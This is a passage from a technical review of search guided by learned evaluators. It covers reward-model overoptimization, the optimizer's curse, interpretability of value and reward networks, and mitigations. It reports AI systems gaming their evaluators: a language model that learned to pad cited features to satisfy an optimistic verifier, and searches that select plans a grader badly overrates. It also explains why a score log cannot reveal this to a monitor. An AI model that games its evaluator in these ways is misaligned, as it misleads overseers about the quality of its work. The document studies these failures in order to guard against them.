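DeepSeek's researchers list three problems with process reward models. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Third, a model trained against such a scorer learns to exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process. The researchers still found these scorers good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

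The researchers tried to use tree search to copy AlphaZero's training loop. The model marked off its reasoning steps, a search guided by a trained value model looked for answers, and the results trained both the language model and the value model for the next round. Text has far more possible continuations at each step than chess, so the researchers limited how many times the search could extend each node, which sometimes left it stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step, but the researchers found it hard to train one that could judge small steps well, and without a better one the loop did not keep improving.

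The paper states that tree search can improve answers when it has an already trained value model, and that the failures do not prove the methods incapable of producing good reasoning models. The attempt to improve the evaluator by searching with it failed. In AlphaZero, that step ties the value network to real results.

DeepSeek instead trained R1 by reinforcement learning, using written rules to check final answers in mathematics and code. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it checks its work, backtracks and tries other approaches. It solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised this to 86.7%. The paper suggests that tree search could similarly complement long reasoning.

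### Width-limited tree search

Xu and colleagues' 2026 method is designed for the long reasoning that newer models produce. If every step has three possible continuations and a solution has 20 steps, the last level of a full tree has about 3.5 billion nodes. Searches with a limited budget tend to use it up near the root and then let the model finish the solution in one go, without further scoring.

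Width-limited tree search allows at most W unfinished solutions at each depth. The program finds the deepest level that is already full and extends only nodes at that level or below, one step at a time. Among those nodes it picks the one with the best combination of average score and exploration bonus. It then scores the new step and backs the score up the tree, much as AlphaZero does. In the basic version the number of nodes is at most

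W × D + N

where D is the maximum depth and N is the number of finished solutions it wants. With W = 16, D = 20 and N = 16, that is 336 nodes. A person could read a tree of that size in full, which nobody could do with billions of nodes.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics, coding or logic problems. The two Llama columns use the same problems and the same model to propose steps, and differ only in the evaluator. The Qwen3 column uses different problems.

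| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, trained process reward model | Llama-3.1-8B judging itself | Qwen3-14B judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no search | 39.6 | 39.6 | 31.5 |
| Best of 16 complete answers | 54.3 | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| Beam search (no backtracking) | 56.9 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The new method had the best average in all three settings. With Qwen3-14B, it generated about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with 115,000 for Monte Carlo tree search and 36,000 for picking the best of 16 answers. Part of that reduction comes from an optional rule that stops the search once enough finished solutions agree. But with Llama and the trained reward model, it used 41% more tokens than best-of-16.

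Xu and colleagues also looked for evidence that backtracking helps. Qwen3-14B solved 111 cases across two sets of AIME problems, and 110 of them involved at least one return to an earlier point. This is weak evidence, since this kind of search backtracks in most cases anyway. In 19 of the cases, though, the program reached a wrong final answer and then recovered, which beam search cannot do.

The two Llama columns are more important for locating the objective. Replacing the trained reward model with Llama's own judgments, without changing the search code, lowered the new method's accuracy by 17.3 percentage points. Switching from best-of-16 to the new search, with the trained reward model in both cases, raised accuracy by 8.2 points. With Llama's own judgments, choosing among 16 answers was barely better than taking the first.

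The program also depends on its evaluator to choose the final solution, which is either the highest-scoring finished solution or the highest-scoring one among those that share the most common answer. Code can detect that a solution is finished, but in these mathematics problems it cannot check during the search whether the answer is right. The rule-scored share is therefore zero even when every branch is complete.

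### How much current practice uses explicit search

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many deployed AI systems run an explicit tree search, but research on it remains active. Wei and colleagues list uses in mathematics, programming, web navigation, question answering with retrieved documents, medicine and chemistry. They report gains of 10% to 40% over the model's single most likely answer where results can be reliably checked, and usually marginal gains on open-ended writing. When the evaluator's scores track correctness poorly, more search can lower accuracy.

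Tree search is also used in training, to find good chains of reasoning and then train a model on them, so that the finished model needs less search or none. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and at each step extends the most promising node anywhere in the tree. When a search fails, it trains the model on the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. A log of such a tree records how the model learned, but it doesn't explain an answer that the finished model gives without searching.

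In a model like R1, the network itself has learned to search, which brings back a version of the arrangement that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to avoid. Unlike the Sokoban network, R1 does much of its searching in readable text, so an inspector can see it switch from one approach to another. But there is no separate evaluator, so the log has no scores for the two approaches, and the inspector has only the model's own account of why it switched.

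## How stronger search selects for an evaluator's mistakes

A search that picks the highest-scoring move, plan or chain of reasoning favours both good candidates and those the evaluator has overrated. The selected candidate's score therefore tends to exceed its true value, even if the evaluator's errors average zero over all candidates.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 scores averages √2 × 1.54, or 2.18.

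Value and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The winner's true value therefore averages only 1.09. With 100 candidates, the winning score averages 3.55 and the true value 1.77. More generally, if values have variance σᵥ² and errors have variance σₑ²,

average true value of the winner = [σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)] × average score of the winner

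More search still helps in this example, because the candidate chosen from 100 is better than the one chosen from 10. But a perfect evaluator would have done as well with about 16 candidates, and anyone who trusted the winning score would expect twice the real gain. This effect is called the optimizer's curse.

More search never hurts here because normally distributed errors are almost never huge. A different evaluator might score 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly but add a bonus to the remaining one's score, regardless of its quality. If the bonus is 100 divided by a random number between 0 and 1, the median bonus is 200, and a few run into the thousands.

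| Candidates | Winning score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, rare huge errors | True value, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 0 | 3.85 |

With up to 100 candidates, the evaluator with rare errors is the better of the two. With 10,000, about ten candidates have bonuses, and the one with the largest bonus wins. That winner is no better than a candidate picked at random, although its score is usually above 1,000. An inspector who tested this evaluator on 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

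Such errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the formal condition, in which P(X > x) is the probability that a quantity X exceeds x:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If the evaluator's errors have a heavier tail than the true values, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error. The paper also describes milder cases in which the true value keeps rising despite the errors.

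However, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that selection can keep improving even when the overall score distribution is heavy-tailed, provided that correct answers dominate the highest scores.

### The 2022 law and its revisions

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on language models. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then selected outputs by the imitations' scores and checked them against the gold model. As selection got stronger, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted

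gold reward = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection shifts the outputs from what the model would ordinarily produce. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward reaches its peak of 1 at about 150 candidates. It is 0.83 with 10 candidates and 0.81 with 10,000.

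In the example with normal errors, the true value keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so β would be about zero. A positive β therefore comes from something the example leaves out, such as an evaluator that becomes less reliable on unusual outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. It measured quality using GPT-4's judgments. The law for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β log d), also fitted the results for these methods.

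Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for the best achievable result. If an evaluator learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and selection may shift the outputs by at most K in KL divergence, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

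where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In the model, the data provide no information about any other response, so even a perfect search can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. Searching harder than about log(pM) brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization.

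To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used the evaluators to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest evaluator, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment barely distinguishes between them. Both imply that more data raises the peak very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

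Both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments used a network as the gold standard. This made thousands of measurements practical, but the experiments don't show whether human preferences would give the same curves.

### Search over reasoning steps

Best-of-n selection applies the evaluator once, to finished outputs. Beam search and tree search also apply it to unfinished ones, so they may never return to a correct line of reasoning that scores badly early on.

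*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that these errors accumulate with depth. The paper calls a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a search keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step. One candidate is viable and its correct score is two points higher than each rival's, but every score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The viable candidate loses 8% of the time against one rival, 18% against three, and 41% against 15, because one of the 15 is likely to have a large error in its favour. With three such rivals at each of ten steps, the search still has a viable candidate at the end only 14% of the time.

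Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable candidates that the evaluator might overrate. Keeping several partial solutions helps, because the search then loses every viable candidate only if several non-viable ones outscore them all, but the errors still accumulate.

Several experiments found that more search could hurt performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of samples, N, increased. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared search guided by learned evaluators with repeated sampling. Guided search did better at first but lost its advantage by 16 samples. The problem was worse on difficult questions and on questions unlike the evaluator's training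 data, where guidance would be most useful.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) increased the number of parallel solutions and candidate steps together, from 1 to 8 of each. On problems outside the evaluator's training domain, step-by-step beam search began to worsen at about 5 of each on OlympiadBench and 3 on SciQA. The researchers used 100 problems from each set.

Other results are more favourable to search. Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with beam search guided by a process reward model, using two language models on four sets of problems. With 16 candidates, beam search did worse in six of the eight comparisons and better in one. Increasing the number to 64 raised beam search's accuracy in all eight, and it then did worse than best-of-N in three and better in four. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) reports that larger tree-search budgets improved the true return on average even when a learned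 value function guided the search, though the improvement was not steady on every benchmark. The gain was 0.025 with the learned values alone and 0.119 when the search could also use rewards.

These experiments show that a search budget that helps on familiar problems can hurt on unfamiliar ones, even with the same search code and evaluator. They don't support a general rule that more search makes results worse.

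### A robot with a faulty simulator

Researchers need both the evaluator's score and a correct score for the same choice to see the divergence directly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained both for a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*. A trained policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each, and a written formula scores it, weighting safety and progress on the task equally. The robot carries out the start of the highest-scoring sequence, then the process repeats.

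The researchers added errors to the simulator that scores the proposals, then rescored the same choices with the unaltered simulator. In some runs, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of an object's predicted position. In others, they made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. The evaluator was not a trained network, but the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with it.

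When the robot placed an apple with the position errors present, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 50 raised the predicted score but lowered the correct score of the same actions. For a frying pan, increasing the number from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct score fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014.

| Tasks and simulator error | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
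|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, no error | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, average over the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The researchers chose the last three rows because they show the effect clearly, and the soda and banana results rest on ten episodes per setting. Across all the cases, more search still helped slightly despite the errors, but it removed only about a fifth as many safety violations as it did with a correct simulator.

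Khattar and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, which discards every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the best of the rest. On the same saved decisions with position errors, this rule chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The simulator had predicted that each of those actions was safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

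The paper also cites two robotics studies of learned scores. Bakshi and Bose found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences reduced the true return by up to 76%. Luo and colleagues found that a learned visual critic scored some attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object higher than successful attempts.

### Why a log of scores can't reveal the divergence

In the frying-pan task, the predicted score in the evaluator's log rises by 65% as the number of candidates increases. On its own, the log looks like a record of successful search. The researchers could see the fall in performance only because they had a second simulator.

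A more detailed log doesn't solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an evaluator that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. It compares two worlds, one in which everything the evaluator accepts is correct and one in which some of it is wrong. The evaluator gives the same verdicts in both, so the complete training record, including every response, score and gradient, has the same probability distribution in both. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the two worlds apart.

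Their proof concerns training, but the reasoning applies equally to a search log. If the evaluator's scores are the only information about quality, the log would look the same whichever high-scoring candidates were really good. An inspector can add new information by checking the arithmetic in a chain of reasoning, or by carrying out a plan and measuring the result. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits, and show that correctness labels for even some of the accepted responses can guide a correction that both reduces errors and increases correct responses.

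In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain the decisions of a coded policy. The policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model cites the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can audit the explanations by computing exactly which features mattered. The model was trained with an imperfect evaluator that rewarded it for citing enough features to determine the decision but did not penalize it for citing irrelevant ones.

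The evaluator's average score on 96 new cases ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The exact score also fell in all ten replication runs of this setup, though by varying amounts. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three decided the matter. When the researchers trained it with the exact score instead, that score rose to 0.871.

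Before training, they had also tested the evaluator on pairs of explanations whose exact scores they knew, and it preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. An inspector can run the same test before a search if enough cases have known answers. The sample should include candidates that the search selects, because a test on random candidates would miss the bias in the results people use. In the first example above, errors average zero over all candidates but 1.77 among winners chosen from 100 candidates.

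### Turner's argument against graders

Turner considers the extreme case of this selection effect, an AI system that examines every possible plan and carries out the one that a grader expects to produce the most diamonds. At least one of those plans probably produces few diamonds but leads the grader to return an enormous number. A planner driven by the grader's output would favor that plan. It doesn't need to tamper with the grader, because it only needs a plan that the grader badly misjudges. Improving the grader reduces these errors, but a stronger planner is better at finding the ones that remain.

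Byrnes's objection to the critic in LeCun's design is a version of this argument. The attacks on KataGo show how well an opponent can find such errors when trained to look for them.

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner contrasts two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. As he gets smarter, he finds ways to earn high ratings without working. The other child cares about working hard. He can still make mistakes, but he has no reason to search for plans that would fool him. If he foresees that a line of thought would mislead him, he can avoid it.

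On this view, values guide a search rather than serving as the score it maximizes, so they can be imperfect. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits of thought about them, and would still like sweets after losing a few. But a grader used to search over every plan has to be right about all of them, because if it wildly overrates even one, the search can choose that plan.

One reply is that values instilled by training could be wrong in the same way. Suppose people reward a system for producing diamonds but occasionally mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds. The system may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its intelligence. People would get the wrong result just as surely, even though the system would not be fooling itself. An imperfect grader can also be good enough if the planner using it can't find its errors.

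Turner answers that instilling good values is difficult, but that a system with them would produce diamonds, whereas a system that maximized a grader's output might not, even if its training had gone as planned. The critic responds that the two designs need to be compared as a whole, including the chance that training instils the wrong values. The exchange eventually narrowed to how much work each design would take.

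Turner's argument applies most directly to an unlimited search over a very wide range of plans. He accepts that the effect is mild for someone choosing among three research projects. Today's search programs also compare a limited number of candidates, which the policy prior has already narrowed down. This helps explain why the experiments found modest losses more often than total failures.

Turner's proposed alternative, a system whose values guide its thinking from within, would be harder to inspect. It would put both the search and the goal back into the weights, leaving people no separate evaluator to log or query.

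### Ways to limit the damage

Stopping the search early is the simplest remedy. In the human-safety tasks, 30 candidates gave better results than 75 and used less computation. But finding the right stopping point requires a measure independent of the evaluator, because the evaluator's score keeps rising. Stopping early also loses any gains a longer search would have made on problems the evaluator judges well.

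**Softer selection.** Instead of always taking the highest score, a program can choose at random, with probabilities that increase with the score:

probability of candidate i ∝ exp(b × scoreᵢ / s)

Here s is the typical spread of the scores, and a larger b makes the program favour high scores more strongly. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm was too weak, b = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was similar when the arm was too responsive and much smaller with position errors. Setting b too low removed most of the benefit of search, and no single setting was best for every error.

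They also adjusted the weights on safety and progress, using correct scores for a sample of decisions. In the human-safety tasks, safe completion then rose from 80% to 86% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, instead of falling. But across the 57 cases not used for the adjustment, the change barely helped when the arm was too responsive, and it made both results worse when the arm was too weak.

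A program can subtract a KL divergence penalty from the score to keep its choices near those the policy would ordinarily make. In MuZero, the policy prior helps in a similar way by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the learned model is most accurate. Aouad and colleagues found that peak reward under an idealized version of the KL penalty grew with the amount of data in the same way as under best-of-N, so the penalty did not remove the limit that the data impose.

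*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs receive bonuses above one million from the rare-bonus evaluator in the first part of this section. The policy's average score rises by more than 10,000, but its average true value doesn't change. Its KL divergence is only about 0.1, less than that of choosing the better of two outputs.

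*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the scores of responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model, on the theory that its worst errors occur there. This could also penalize good but unusual solutions. Another method averages the scores of several evaluators. In the first example, averaging four evaluators with independent errors would raise the true value of the highest-scoring of 100 candidates from 1.77 to 2.24, but scoring would take four times as much computation. If all four evaluators overrate long answers, averaging does not remove that error. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

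**Keeping different candidates.** Joo and Klabjan's remedy deals with shared errors. If an evaluator overrates one partial solution, it probably overrates similar ones too, and a beam search can fill up with near-copies of the same mistake. Their program therefore chooses the set of partial solutions that maximizes

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities between all pairs in the set)

where B reflects how unreliable the scores seem to be, and the sum also counts each solution's similarity to itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

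| Language model | Candidates | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The penalty added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 candidates. It also made the search less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the step scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while beam search with the penalty lost 1.4%.

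The penalty makes the log harder to interpret. The program measures similarity by comparing vectors from inside the process reward model, so a partial solution can now be dropped because of how the model represents it internally, as well as how the model scores it. An inspector can recompute the penalty from the formula, but the formula doesn't show which features of the text made two solutions count as similar.

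## Looking inside learned evaluators

With external search, an inspector knows which network to examine. In AlphaZero or a system that searches with a reward model, the inspector can start from the score that the search uses and ask which activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) produced it. But the criterion behind that score is still spread over millions or billions of weights.

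### Presence, influence and prediction

Suppose an inspector suspects that a reward model favours long answers. Three different findings could seem to confirm it.

| Finding | Test | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Recover the concept from the network's activations | The activations carry information about an answer's length |
| Influence | Change the concept, or the activations that carry it, and keep the rest fixed | Lengthening an answer raises its score |
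| Prediction | Write down the criteria, rank new cases by them and compare with the network's ranking | The listed criteria, including length, show which of two new answers will score higher |

A network can register a concept that has no effect on its score, so presence doesn't establish influence. A concept can also influence the score without predicting it well. If a criterion explains a share r² of the variation in scores, and both follow a joint normal distribution, then

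share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(√r²) / π

If length explains a quarter of the variation (an r² of 0.25), ranking new answers by length gets 67% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. An r² of 0.75 gives 83%, and reaching 95% requires an r² of about 0.98. These figures are optimistic for a search, which often chooses between leading candidates with similar scores.

Only successful prediction makes an objective readable. Most of the work on learned evaluators has established presence, and some of it has established influence.

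### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network that had learned only from its own games. They defined a concept as any function a program can compute from a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones came from the handwritten evaluator of Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for features such as mobility, king safety and threats.

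The researchers ran positions from 100,000 recorded human games through the network and saved the activations at each of its 20 layers. For each concept and layer, they trained a probe, which tries to reproduce the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations in the layer. Training fits the weights w and the constant b, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one might learn to compute the concept on its own. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 new positions and repeated the procedure on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

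In the longer first version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report that the probes could barely recover Stockfish's total score early in training. Accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps, probes reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts became easier to recover from about 32,000 steps. Within the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Threats and the balance of pieces were easiest to recover from early layers and much harder to recover from later ones, and the probes could hardly recover some pawn concepts from any layer.

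These results show that information about a concept is present in the network, much as a decoder does for MuZero's hidden states. But a probe may have found something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. Changing the position could help distinguish the two, but in chess it is hard to change one thing without changing another. If a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

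The probes also run in the wrong direction for reading an objective. They predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, whereas an inspector needs to predict AlphaZero's score from concepts that people understand. McGrath and colleagues tried this too, fitting the formula

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

to the value network's output on 100,000 positions. The list c contains the concept values, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the fitted weights approached the values in chess textbooks by 128,000 steps. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, material and space mattered first. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

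Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described a similar order before seeing the other results. He compared games between saved versions of the program and concluded that it first learned what pieces were worth and then how to judge attacks on the king.

The weights are a useful rough guide to what AlphaZero's evaluations depend on, but a formula can have sensible weights and still fit badly. An inspector would need to know how much of the variation in the value output the six concepts explain, and the paper's text does not report this. The researchers also split each layer's activations into 36 factors without using human labels. Most of the factors in the later layers, which are closest to the score, remain unexplained.

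Networks trained in the same way can differ in ways that their shared concepts don't explain. Probes for concepts gave very similar results on a second training run of AlphaZero. But after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs gave a policy prior of about 90% to one standard reply, and the other two gave a similar prior to another. Both replies are sound. This example concerns the policy prior, not the value network.

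### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's search tree to look for new ones. From each starting position, they compared the line of play that the search rated best with lines it rated clearly worse. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger at each step along the best line than along the others. Each direction they found was an unnamed candidate concept.

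The researchers kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept counted as new if activations from AlphaZero's own games could represent it better than activations from human games could. This second test removed 27.1% of the remainder.

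Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and 24 of 51 afterward. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

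This comes closer to prediction than the probes do, because the players had to anticipate AlphaZero's choices in new positions, but they still missed more than half. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves. The players were also predicting the whole of AlphaZero, including its search.

One of the puzzles also shows why a short list of criteria can fail. AlphaZero plans to give up its queen, worth nine points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. The sacrifice works only because an earlier bishop move provoked Black into advancing a pawn one square. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses, even though counting pieces gives both versions the same score.

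Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting tactical weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may be incomplete. A strong player might learn to apply such a concept from examples, but the description is too vague to use for ranking positions.

### Look-ahead inside a leaf score

A search log records each leaf score as a single number, which doesn't show how the network produced it. McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network looks ahead when it evaluates a position. Its activations carry information about whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. They also examined the largest errors of a probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score from those activations. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish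 did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluator can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search code continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so it helps if the network's score accounts for the rest of the exchange.

Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, which shows that information about that move is present in the network. To test whether such information affects the network's output, the researchers replaced the activations at one square with activations from a run on an altered position and measured how far the network's preference for the correct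 move fell. The effect was unusually large at squares where pieces would land later in the winning line. Blocking a single connection that carried information between two such squares also had an unusually large effect.

Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which would make its look-ahead a search. Later evidence from Cruz suggests that it does compare them. Cruz also found that the network's look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

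This research concerns the policy output, whereas leaf scores come from the value output. In AlphaZero, the two outputs share all 20 layers of the network's main body. Look-ahead computed there is available to the value output, which may or may not use it. If it does, the evaluator makes part of the comparison between future moves internally, and the search log doesn't record that part.

Finding the look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict what the network will choose, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats these tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right move in its middle layers but drops it before the output. The paper concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. An inspector who had found the look-ahead and confirmed its influence would therefore have mispredicted the network's choice in these puzzles.

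### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Reward models pose a further problem, because no program like Stockfish can compute "honest" or "helpful" from a piece of text. Many researchers therefore let a second network propose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a list of activations x as a much longer list of features h, of which only a few are active at a time, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

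h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations x̂, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as an apology or a line of code. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and labels it.

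*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that the score is a weighted sum of features. A feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8 to the score. An inspector can see what each feature contributes, which is more than an ordinary reward model allows. But the earlier layers of the network still determine when each feature is active, and a feature's label is only a guess about when that happens.

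People can test the guess. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which a language model writes a label from some examples and then predicts which unseen texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, which depends partly on the mix of texts. If the feature is active in one text in ten, always answering "inactive" scores 90%.

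A feature can have an accurate label and still have little influence on a model's output. The same paper compared 90 autoencoders and found that those with more predictable features were only slightly better for steering a language model's output (a correlation of about 0.3). The label test also measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not how well it predicts the reward model's score. The objective would be readable only if someone could predict how the reward model ranks new answers from the labels and weights alone.

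*SAFER* (2025) feeds a reward model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred as safer and one that they rejected, and looks for features that differ between the two. It then uses these features to choose which training pairs to corrupt or remove. Small changes to the selected data substantially weakened or improved safety with little effect on ordinary conversation. The features can therefore identify influential training examples, which is useful for repairing a reward model, but this doesn't show that a list of the features would predict the finished model's scores.

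Comparing high-scoring with low-scoring texts can also produce misleading labels. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. The median length was 1,211 words for the high-reward texts and 453 for the low-reward texts. A feature that separates the two groups might track good reasoning, but it might just as well track length or whether the solution was finished. Comparing finished and unfinished solutions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

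### Scoring every short answer

An inspector can also study a reward model through its scores alone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values, such as what the greatest thing ever is. The results are complete for one-token answers, so nobody has to guess which ones to try. Reward models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. The models also tended to overrate common words, and their rankings changed with the framing of the question.

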